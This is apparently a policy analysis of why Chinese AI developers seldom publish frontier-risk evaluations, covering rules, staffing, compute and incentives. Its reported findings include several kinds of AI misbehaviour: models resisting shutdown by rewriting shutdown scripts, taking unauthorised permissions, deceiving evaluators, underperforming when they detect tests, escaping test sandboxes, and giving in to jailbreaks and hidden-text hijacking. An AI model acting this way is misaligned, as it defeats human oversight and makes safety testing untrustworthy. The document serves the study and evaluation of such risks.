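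For its 2026 evaluations, CAICT invited companies to register for testing in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. This could produce more information about named models. But a company that expects a poor result can decline to register, so a list of certificates would overrepresent models that do well.

### Do the governance frameworks change this?

The best evidence that Chinese policy is concerned with more than content is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a series of documents from TC260. The first came out in September 2024, and a new version has followed each September. The documents show that people close to the main regulator have thought about frontier risks in some detail.

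Version 2.0 went well beyond the first. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the new version's warning that terrorists could use AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 recommended that developers keep such sensitive material out of training data. To address loss of control, it proposed circuit breakers and a "one-click" way to stop a system in extreme situations. It also contained the series' first substantial discussion of open-weight models, including the danger that criminals could use them to train malicious ones.

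Version 3.0, from September 2026, is more specific about how models misbehave. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a task may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports that some models disabled scripts meant to shut them down, and that others performed worse on purpose after noticing that they were being tested. Some models had broken out of isolated test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

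A model that behaves well only when it notices it is being tested could answer all 2,000 questions in the content standard's test acceptably. The committee responsible for the test has described this kind of failure, but the test is not built to catch it.

None of this obliges a developer to act. Sheehan and Singer say that version 2.0 is not a binding regulatory document. Version 3.0 is also guidance. TC260 presents it as a continuation of the first two versions and says it aims to build consensus on how to prevent and manage AI risks in practice. A company could ignore the passage on deceptive models, publish nothing about the subject and still complete its filing.

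Guidance may matter more in China than this suggests. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with comparable documents. TC260 published a draft plan for supporting standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Companies that expect the guidance to become binding soon have some reason to prepare now.

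Chinese guidance has given more space to frontier risks, but recommendations on content were the first to become requirements, which still favours the content explanation. By October 2025, the standards that TC260 had completed from its plan included rules on labelling AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer judge that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and other concerns playing a smaller part.

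The standard for grading risks could eventually change that. The grades in version 2.0 depend on how a system is used, how many people it reaches and how intelligent it is. If regulators required stricter tests for the most intelligent systems, China's rules would include a duty that depends on capability. SemiAnalysis could not find one in the current rules.

### What the rules leave unexplained

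The content standard does not forbid publishing test results. Officials could still discourage publication in private, but a general ban is hard to reconcile with what Zhipu and DeepSeek have published. Zhipu's results for GLM-5.3 went well beyond content, and DeepSeek has since published a policy on systemic risk. Both companies are under the same regulator as those that publish nothing.

Differences between companies are a serious problem for this explanation. The five start-ups published results about five times as often as ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and a rule that applies to everyone cannot by itself produce that difference. The three larger companies may publish less because they have more to lose, since they run enormous consumer platforms and need the regulator's goodwill in many other businesses. In that case, fear of the consequences would explain the difference, rather than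 the content of the rules.

Mistral, a French company, also failed the Safety Index's risk assessment, and Chinese content rules don't explain why it doesn't describe its tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer needs no special reason to leave out work that is expensive, potentially embarrassing and not required.

Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped the state draft the 2025 content standard, alongside universities, police researchers and other companies. With dozens of participants, no single developer can have had much control over the result, but any of them could have proposed a test for whether models help with biological weapons. The rules may therefore reflect the companies' priorities as well as shape them.

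The rules explain why Chinese companies do so much content testing and why the results go to officials. They also make it convenient for companies to do no more than that. They do not explain why one company stops there while another also tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks and publishes the results.

### New standards on the way

Chinese authorities have promised more rules, which could show more clearly how much the rules matter. The industry ministry is involved in the state-led safety benchmark that Chen described in July 2026. The benchmark goes beyond political content but is still far from covering biological weapons or loss of control.

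On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could apply before release, when a developer can still delay a dangerous model or keep its parameters private. But the content standard already covers training data and updates, so the phrase "whole life cycle" alone doesn't show that regulators intend to require frontier evaluations.

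There is some demand for clearer instructions. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that testing AI systems for safety was becoming harder, that traditional management methods were proving hard to adapt, and that industry urgently needed a comprehensive framework for action. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, expects the authorities to keep exploring risk tiers, pre-deployment tests and disclosure for open-weight models.

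Of these, disclosure would do most to change what the public can read. New tests alone might only produce more confidential results. If regulators added pass and refusal rates to the information every provider must disclose, companies would have to publish figures they already hold. Outsiders would still learn little about frontier risks, but they could then compare how Chinese services perform on the tests Chinese law has made routine.

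## Do Chinese developers lack the people and computing power to do this work?

China's content rules don't stop companies from testing for frontier risks, but the companies may have too few specialists and too little time and computing power to do so. If so, they publish nothing because they have no results to publish, and calls for openness would achieve little until they had more staff and chips.

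The most thorough testing is demanding. Graylin and colleagues write that evaluators need access to the systems that train and run a model, to saved copies from different stages of its training, and to the internal values it computes as it runs. They also have to know how safety training affects a model's other abilities, and how test questions can leak into training data and spoil a test. Institutions that build frontier models acquire this expertise, and outside testers can't easily match it. Developers also own the saved copies and employ the engineers who made them, so if they lack anything, it is people whose job is to look for danger.

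### Safety staff and research

Public figures on safety staff are scarce. The most concrete comes from ByteDance, whose AI research unit, Seed, created an Alignment & Preparedness team in October 2026 and began recruiting 10 researchers for it in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that the team's work will include preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Chinese newspaper The Paper reported that no other frontier laboratory in the country had a dedicated safety and alignment department.

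The figure of ten counts only vacancies, not the whole team, and any headcount depends on what counts as safety work. Two months earlier, ByteDance reportedly formed another department for AI data and safety. It grew out of a data team, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists its tasks as finding, generating, cleaning and grading data for the company's models. Counting everyone there as safety staff would make ByteDance look much better prepared for frontier risks than it probably is.

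The other eight developers do not appear to have published comparable figures. Western companies do not report the size of their safety teams on a common basis either, so any ratio of Chinese to American safety staff would be a guess.

Research papers give a rough idea of how many people in China could do the work. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* report of July 2026 counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. At most eight could be at companies, and probably fewer, since state-backed institutes also do this research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory alone co-authored about one paper in ten.

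China has a growing number of safety researchers, most of whom work outside the AI developers. Developers could hire them or pay for their help, but independent work seems to have little funding so far. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China had "basically no money", though EconoTimes notes that no figures are available on how much they receive. Corvino also argued that commercial safety testers depend on customers willing to pay. The most obvious customers are the developers, so a shortage of testers may partly result from the developers' lack of interest.

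Clement Neo, who runs Neo Research, a safety-testing laboratory in Singapore, also describes a difference in priorities. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports his view that Western laboratories such as Anthropic have invested heavily in alignment research, which tries to make models act as people intend, while Chinese laboratories have concentrated on capability scores. A company that employs a large team to raise those scores can presumably afford a small one to look for dangers.

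### The argument about American chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and several people at the World AI Conference in July 2026 blamed these controls for weak testing, reasoning that a laboratory short of resources is more likely to cut corners. They told Graylin and colleagues that the United States would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power if it really made safety a priority.

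They had an interest in claiming that chip controls make AI more dangerous, though the claim could still be true. At the conference, Chinese contacts most often asked for the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. They also asked for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Alibaba and Tencent, two of the nine developers, are lobbying against their own listings.

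Chinese developers do face a shortage of advanced chips. Engineers at the conference described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. Adapting a model to Chinese chips also takes a lot of engineering time. This may hurt testing more than the chip shortage does, because it occupies engineers who could otherwise build tests, such as simulated networks for the model to attack.

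Still, Graylin and colleagues call the scarcity manageable rather than a crisis. Paul Triolo, one of the four contributors, expects Chinese developers to have more computing power at home and abroad by the end of 2026. If a lack of chips were the main obstacle, developers should publish fuller risk reports as their computing power grows.

Access to chips evidently isn't enough to make a company report on its models' risks. American export controls don't stop xAI or Mistral from buying Nvidia's best chips, yet in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, xAI got a D- for risk assessment and Mistral failed.

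### What a modest report costs

A developer can produce a useful report with the least labor and computing power by running public benchmarks on a finished model. The questions already exist, software can mark many of the answers, and the model is usually running for customers anyway. Suppose the developer picks 30 benchmarks of 500 questions each and asks every question three times. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, the tests use 450 million tokens.

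DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on one platform, OpenRouter, in the week after its release in October 2026, according to AsiaOne. The hypothetical set of benchmarks would use about as many tokens as the model processed there in an average eight seconds.

Tests of agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens. Making 5,000 attempts at two million tokens each would use 10 billion tokens, equal to three minutes of the same traffic. These quantities are invented, a larger model would need more computing power per token, and some of the OpenRouter traffic may have run on other companies' chips. But even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 100, the agent tests would equal only about five hours of that traffic.

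Staff time is the larger expense. Someone has to choose the tests, build the simulated environments, and read the records to see whether the model cheated or refused to try. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, published on 26 November 2026, has five named authors and appeared 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the model. If all five had worked on nothing else in that time, the report would have taken about a year and a half of one person's work. They may have had help from colleagues, and they could reuse methods from earlier tests, so a company starting from nothing might need longer.

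A developer that had raised as much as DeepSeek could easily afford such a report, even if it cost $1 million. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round was worth $15 billion, and $1 million is less than 0.01% of that.

Trials with human participants take more labour and money. To find out whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, a developer must compare people who use it with people who don't. If 100 volunteers each spend two weeks on the tasks, they work 1,000 days in total, which is more than four years of labour for one person. The developer also has to pay for laboratory space, safety supervision and biologists to design the tasks and judge the results.

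By the time such a trial ends, the company may have moved on to another model. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash before Concordia AI had published its much simpler assessment of V4 Pro. Even the three leading American developers had published no such trials on their current flagship models by June 2026. A shortage of money and specialists is probably an obstacle to these trials, both in China and elsewhere.

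### Small organisations that test many models

Concordia AI is far smaller than most of the companies whose models it tests, yet it publishes results regularly. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It combines benchmarks with red-teaming and applies the same tests to models from many developers, so readers can compare the models and follow changes over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* points out that one-off evaluations by outsiders cannot show such changes.

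The platform gives each model a Risk Index in each of the four areas. The index must reflect more than capability, because OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, which are among the most capable, scored consistently low in an early set of results. The scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in some areas. Over the year those results covered, the highest score recorded so far rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

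In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform three weeks earlier, so a change in method may explain part of the increase.

Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro examined a single model in more depth. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed the fee in advance, but did not review or change the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, of which 16 test the model's capabilities, 13 its behaviour and 7 its resistance to attack, by the count in Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The report covers the platform's four areas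 of risk and adds a fifth, harmful manipulation.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than the best models' in all five areas, and that its safety had improved substantially since the previous version. But it warned that weaker capabilities do not necessarily make a model less risky in use. V4 Pro still attempted persuasion on harmful topics clearly more often than the other models did. The main concerns about misuse were cyberattacks and biological tasks. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers used jailbreaks that adapted to its responses. It also rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without external guardrails, and in 12% with them.

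Concordia AI ran all these tests through the model's ordinary programming interface, without seeing its internal workings. DeepSeek could have run them on its own machines.

Another Chinese organisation, Fangcun AI, ran the October 2026 tests that found DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software. Fangcun is a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. AsiaOne reports that the group carried out 34 evaluations in three weeks through DeepSeek's public interface, with no funding, free computing power or special access from the company. News of its results came 11 days after the model's release, whereas the median delay is 42 days when Chinese developers publish results late.

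Neo Research is another small operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that its two founders tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. They adapted an Anthropic test that puts a model in fictional situations where something threatens its goals or continued operation.

Their results also show that cheap testing has limits, because a model may recognise a test and adjust its answers. On a measure of this behaviour, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%, The Next Web reports. An Anthropic model scored nearly 80%, so the problem isn't unique to China. Fangcun AI and Concordia AI also encountered it, and Concordia AI therefore advises caution about its own results on shutdown. A developer can look for the problem in a model's internal workings, but that takes specialists. As models improve, reports that rely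 on standard tests of behaviour will therefore become less informative, and trustworthy reports will cost more to produce.

### Which missing reports can a shortage explain?

The four internet giants had far more money than most of the five start-ups but published results less often, which is evidence against this explanation. ByteDance may well have had too few safety researchers before October 2026, but it could have hired ten of them years earlier.

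A staff shortage is a better explanation for late reports. A start-up with few qualified people might reasonably have them prepare a model for launch first and evaluate it afterwards. The argument about chips is also more plausible as a claim about priorities than about capacity. Companies that compete fiercely for scarce chips and engineers may drop any work that does not help the next release, even if it needs few of either.

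| Missing report | What the developer would need | Can a shortage explain its absence? |
|---|---|---|
| Results it already has | A decision to publish | No |
| Public benchmarks on its best model | A few staff and very little computing power | Hardly, at any of the nine |
| Tests of agents and resistance to jailbreaks | Simulated environments and weeks of staff time | Partly, at a small start-up |
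| Expert red-teaming and study of the model's internal workings | Security specialists, biologists and experienced engineers | Often at start-ups, less so at the giants |
| Trials with human participants | Volunteers, laboratories and months of work | Yes, at most companies |

No company could do all of this for every release. But Alibaba, for example, has enough staff to run public benchmarks on its best model each year. Writing a safety framework takes even less computing power, though a company needs some test results to set sensible thresholds.

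ByteDance will soon be a useful test case. If its new team gets the researchers and computing power that Seed promised, and the company still publishes nothing about frontier risks, a lack of resources will no longer be a good excuse.

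## Do developers doubt the risks, or keep quiet about them?

A company that can afford a modest risk report but publishes none may believe there is little to report, or may know something it doesn't want to disclose. Its actions are better evidence of which is true than its managers' statements. If it spends money guarding against a risk, it probably doesn't doubt that risk, and it can only be concealing test results if it has run tests.

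### What Chinese experts write about frontier risks

In an October 2026 article, SemiAnalysis reviewed 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials. Technical scientists discussed frontier risk in 86% of their texts, legal scholars in 22% and officials in 23%.

Scientists in China who understand how the models work evidently write a good deal about these risks, while people who draft and interpret rules mostly write about other subjects. Engineers at the AI companies have much the same training as these scientists, and Zhipu and Moonshot both came out of Tsinghua University. Their researchers have probably encountered the arguments, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the companies' silence.

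The percentages don't show what anyone believes, though. An author can discuss a risk to dismiss it, and a scientist who finds the subject silly may never write anything that such a review would include. The 102 texts also come from experts and officials, who do not decide what Alibaba or MiniMax publishes. SemiAnalysis looked at company founders too, and some of them have said nothing in public about frontier risk. A founder may stay silent out of disbelief, caution or a dislike of interviews, so silence doesn't show whether they doubt the risks or are concealing their concerns.

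Some Chinese scientists do much more than discuss the risks. Graylin and colleagues credit Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing with pushing Chinese research to cover catastrophic and even existential dangers. Zeng has also co-written an editorial on AI risk in *National Science Review*.

### Distrust of American warnings

Much of what sounds like doubt in China is suspicion of the people giving the warnings. In September 2026 several American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, and Zhu Songchun, a prominent AI scientist in Beijing, have also argued that American warnings serve American interests.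 The suspicion has an obvious basis, because a slowdown agreed while American companies are ahead might keep them ahead.

A DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, gave a more personal version that month in a blog post that spread widely. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips calculate efficiently, and expected AI to write them as well as he does within a year. In Zhang's (2026) translation in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu feared that a few technology companies could control the best AI while everyone else makes do with feeble versions. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI cheaply and openly. He kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped.

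Liu plainly does not doubt that AI will become very powerful. He objects to who would own it. A colleague who shared that objection, or who rejected a slowdown, could still want DeepSeek to test its models for dangers. But the suspicion might make a company reluctant to publish a long document about the dangers of its own model, if doing so looked like a contribution to Anthropic's campaign.

Liu censored himself on politics in the post but wrote freely about superhuman AI. He broke off a passage on a future communist society because he was worried that censors would block it. One blog post can't establish which subjects are off limits.

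Chinese officials who reject American warnings about AI have also issued their own (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, including a threat to the security of the political regime. According to Lee, Chen began with hostile forces that use synthetic video and automated accounts to divide society, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and better monitoring, but not slower development.

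In November an essay in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, came much closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan, one of the analysts who examined TC260's framework, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change in policy, and it does not call for a slowdown.

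The *Qiushi* essay makes it harder to argue that loss of control is a taboo subject, since a company that mentions it can now cite the Party's own journal. The essay cannot explain the SemiAnalysis count, which ended two months before the essay appeared.

### What company leaders seem to believe

Several AI experts long insisted that China's government and laboratories were not "AGI-pilled", as Thompson (2026) puts it in *How China Thinks About AI*. They meant that Chinese leaders did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), or did not base their plans on it. If the experts were right, Chinese companies had little reason to test for dangers that only such systems would pose.

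Some Chinese companies now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs, who reports both remarks, has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI stands for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Graylin and colleagues heard something similar in Shanghai, where Chinese laboratories defined AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several.

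Someone with this outlook could worry about a model that helps criminals and still think it far-fetched that a model would escape human control. The people Graylin and colleagues spoke to had roughly these priorities. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' concerns, and Graylin and colleagues expected proposals about it to win little support in China. They thought joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

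Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote about the risks of AI in a letter in July 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he has since said recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world". Meanwhile, Zhipu is trying to build a model that trains itself. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since Liu described the same predicament at DeepSeek, but it shows that a leader's stated concern is a poor guide to what the company will do.

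Zhipu is a better example. Lee writes that it was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments in 2024, and so it promised to publish a safety framework. By June 2026 it had not done so. Doubt about the risks is an unconvincing explanation, because Zhipu had publicly accepted the premise of frontier risk. The company may have found it easy to make the promise and then put off the work.

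A company's actions are more convincing than its speeches when they require a sacrifice. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and that Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. A company doesn't normally weaken its product because of a danger it considers imaginary. Moonshot may have been more concerned about officials or foreign customers than about potential victims of cyberattacks, and the laboratory leaders whom Graylin and colleagues met described Alibaba's earlier decisions to keep some models closed as purely commercial. Even so, Moonshot must have had some idea of its model's cyber capabilities before it decided to reduce them.

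According to Lee, Chinese developers worry most about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, because a violation can jeopardise their future business. A manager who sincerely believes in frontier risk may still never get round to addressing it, because a catastrophe that may or may not happen years from now is hard to put first when the company could lose its standing next month. Developers could therefore publish little about the risks without doubting or concealing them. This explanation seems to fit most of what company leaders have said better than outright doubt does.

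### Does being behind make a model safe?

A developer can also accept that frontier risks are real but think that its own model doesn't pose them. It may reason that if stronger models are available, anyone who wants help with an attack will use those, so a weaker model adds little danger. It may also expect the makers of the strongest models to have found the worst problems first.

Chinese developers trail the best American ones. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes Tang Jie as saying in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". The size of the gap is less clear. In June 2026 David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it, according to Axios' *China's AI advances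 collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported at the end of November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

Even nine months is a short time. Suppose an American developer finds in January that its new model gives novices real help with a known pathogen. A Chinese model nine months behind would reach the same level in October, and the danger would be just as great, whatever American models could do by then. A developer that is behind has advance notice of which tests to run, but it benefits only if it runs them.

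The comparison with stronger American models also leaves out safeguards. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can block dangerous requests and cut off suspicious accounts, but it can't do this when a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own machine. An attacker wants the best model without effective safeguards, and in mid-2026 that model was probably Chinese. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that Zhipu's model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June, and probably the best of them at cyberattacks.

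GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models. One CAISI test scored models on how powerful an attack they could build from each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57% for its restricted Mythos Preview. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to an OpenAI model released six months earlier. In cyber ability, one of the areas where a lag matters most, it resembled an Anthropic model released only four months earlier.

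Remler argues for this reason that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, and pay less attention to their distance behind American ones. Biology gives him a good example. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of a virology test on which human experts averaged 22.6%. R1 was behind the best American models and ahead of the virologists. (Answering questions about laboratory problems is much easier than doing the laboratory work, so the score does not show that R1 could help someone make a weapon.)

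The reasoning holds in some cases. If Zhipu has already released a stronger open-weight model, a weaker one from StepFun gives attackers little they don't already have, and StepFun could reasonably test it lightly. The reasoning was also more persuasive a year or two ago. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that no Chinese model had reached a level at which its developer should stop work, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Quietly Tests Safeguards Against AI Self-Replication*. But the laboratory knew this because it had run the tests. Before a developer can claim to be safe because it is behind, it has to measure how far behind it is in the areas that matter.

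The argument stops being valid as models improve, perhaps without anyone at the company noticing. In July 2026 Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, expected open-weight models to pose cyber and biological risks close to those of Mythos. He told the *South China Morning Post* that China might then find them too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026).

### Silence about risks that nobody doubts

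If doubt about the risks were the main cause, companies would say little about loss of control and a fair amount about hacking, which Chinese officials, scientists and companies all take seriously. Zhipu's publications on GLM-5.2 do not fit this pattern. CAISI compared what Zhipu had reported about the model with CAISI's own results.

| Subject | What Zhipu reported | What CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
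| Coding | Strongest open model; roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Probably the strongest open-weight model, but well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | No benchmark results | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Resistance to hijacking, where hidden text in an email or document takes over an agent | No benchmark results | Never hijacked by publicly known attacks; probably better than other open-weight models |
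| Safeguards against misuse | No benchmark results | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to build an attack in ten practical tasks; answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models |

Zhipu published nothing on the last three rows of the table. All three concern ordinary misuse, so doubts about runaway AI don't explain its silence. Doubt doesn't explain the companies' silence about content tests either, since Chinese companies know that forbidden content is a risk to their business.

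The table is also hard to reconcile with deliberate silence. GLM-5.2 did well at resisting hijackers, which would have interested business customers who let an agent read their email. A company that published selectively would have put that result in its announcement, but Zhipu left it out. Zhipu may not have run the test, or may have thought readers didn't care. It could also have worried that reporting one safety result would invite questions about the others, but that seems less likely.

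Remler describes a different episode that suggests inattention. When Chinese developers moved to reasoning models, their models refused far fewer of the harmful biology questions on one public benchmark. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 6% between successive models at Tencent, from 96% to 7% at ByteDance, and from 34% to under 1% at MiniMax. Refusals recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the fall, and Remler concludes that the developers were fitting safeguards to published scores.

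A company that checked each model before release would be unlikely to miss a 90-point drop. Tencent and ByteDance either did not run such a check or ran it and released the models anyway. The quick recovery suggests that the repair was not very difficult, so a company that knew about the problem had little apparent reason to leave it in place and risk exposure by a public test. The simpler explanation is that the companies did not check, though the timing alone can't prove it.

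### Reasons a company might have to stay quiet

Observers most often say that Chinese developers keep quiet to avoid trouble with regulators. Sarah Sun, who runs AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, contrasts Chinese and American companies in an article by Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. She says American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising, while Chinese companies tend to avoid publicising risks because a model that looks risky struggles to win acceptance from China's regulators and investors.

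Developers may plausibly keep quiet for fear of displeasing officials, particularly if they depend on official goodwill for many other products. Chinese testers seem to treat naming models that do badly as a sensitive matter, since even CAICT, which sells no chatbot, anonymises most of its findings. But a bad result in a frontier test has no formal consequence in China comparable to that of failing a content test, so developers would have to fear informal displeasure. State bodies have also discussed the same dangers openly, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory named DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in its 2025 research on self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines without human oversight.

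Foreign governments give Chinese developers a more concrete reason for caution. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, and its parent agency, the US standards body NIST, said their shortcomings might pose a risk to national security. The US Commerce Secretary then called reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted", as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A Chinese company could well conclude that if it admitted a weakness, the US government would cite it in the next warning or use it to justify sanctions against the company.

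For open-weight models, however, silence gives very little protection. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public site and ran it on its own servers, without needing Zhipu's help or permission. It dated its assessment 8 July, about three weeks after the release. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish such assessments within 72 hours. A developer that hides a bad result about a model anyone can download gains a few weeks before a foreign government announces the result in its own words. Concealment makes more sense for a closed model, which outsiders can test only through the company's service.

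Developers that publish nothing about risks also invite criticism. Remler notes that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions testing for biological risks, and then writes that Chinese developers have done nothing to address those risks. The second claim does not follow from the first, but a developer that had run even a modest biology test could have rebutted him by releasing the results. He also finds the lack of documentation commercially strange, since the maker of an open-weight model would normally want to give potential users more information.

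Investors may give developers more reason to keep quiet than they used to. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. CAISI put the value at $65 billion by mid-July, about 600 times the company's 2025 revenue. Shareholders who pay that much are betting on future growth, and a report that the company's best model helps hackers could unsettle them. DeepSeek, which was raising money in October, had similar reasons to be careful. Still, its backers included Tencent, according to Peng. An investor that builds its own models can ask for test results in private and understand them, so public silence mostly keeps information from small shareholders.

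Going public also creates some pressure to discuss risks. A company that sells shares in Hong Kong must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business, and both Zhipu and MiniMax had to produce one. Prospectus warnings tend to be general because their purpose is to protect the company if something goes wrong later. A warning such as "Our models may produce harmful output" gives no information about GLM-5.2 in particular. SemiAnalysis counted just three releases for which companies had mentioned safety to the press or investors but nowhere else. There is therefore little sign that companies told investors anything about specific models that they did not tell the public.

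The Chinese state may also want some results kept private, or companies may expect it to. According to Graylin and colleagues, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Foreign customers provide a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue. Published test results showing that a model excels at breaking into networks might persuade officials to restrict foreign access to it, which would cost its maker considerable revenue.

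Laboratory leaders in Shanghai said that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Graylin and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile this with news reports of a planned restriction: the laboratories did not yet know about it, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction was narrower than a general move away from open models. In any of these cases, fear of a restriction is too recent to explain developers' silence in 2023 or 2024. Companies with that fear would also have reason to avoid advertising their models' abilities, yet Zhipu announced that GLM-5.2 was close to Anthropic's best public models at coding, which officials could use as a starting point for estimating its hacking ability.

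Under a 2021 rule, Chinese organisations must report security flaws in network products to the authorities before disclosing them publicly, Remler notes. If a model discovers real flaws in a browser during a cyber test, its developer may have to wait before describing them. But the developer could still publish the model's score, which wouldn't reveal the flaws.

Each of these motives is believable for some company at some time, but that isn't evidence that any company acted on it. Western developers also have regulators, investors and critics, so motives that nearly all developers share can't explain much about which ones stay silent.

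### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

The best direct evidence that a Chinese developer kept results to itself is a 2025 report in the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks and had not published the findings. Chang and Hsiao, who summarise the story, say that details of the scope and timing were unavailable and that attempts to get comment from DeepSeek failed. CoinCentral, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that the tests focused on self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities. It does not say which models DeepSeek tested or what the results were.

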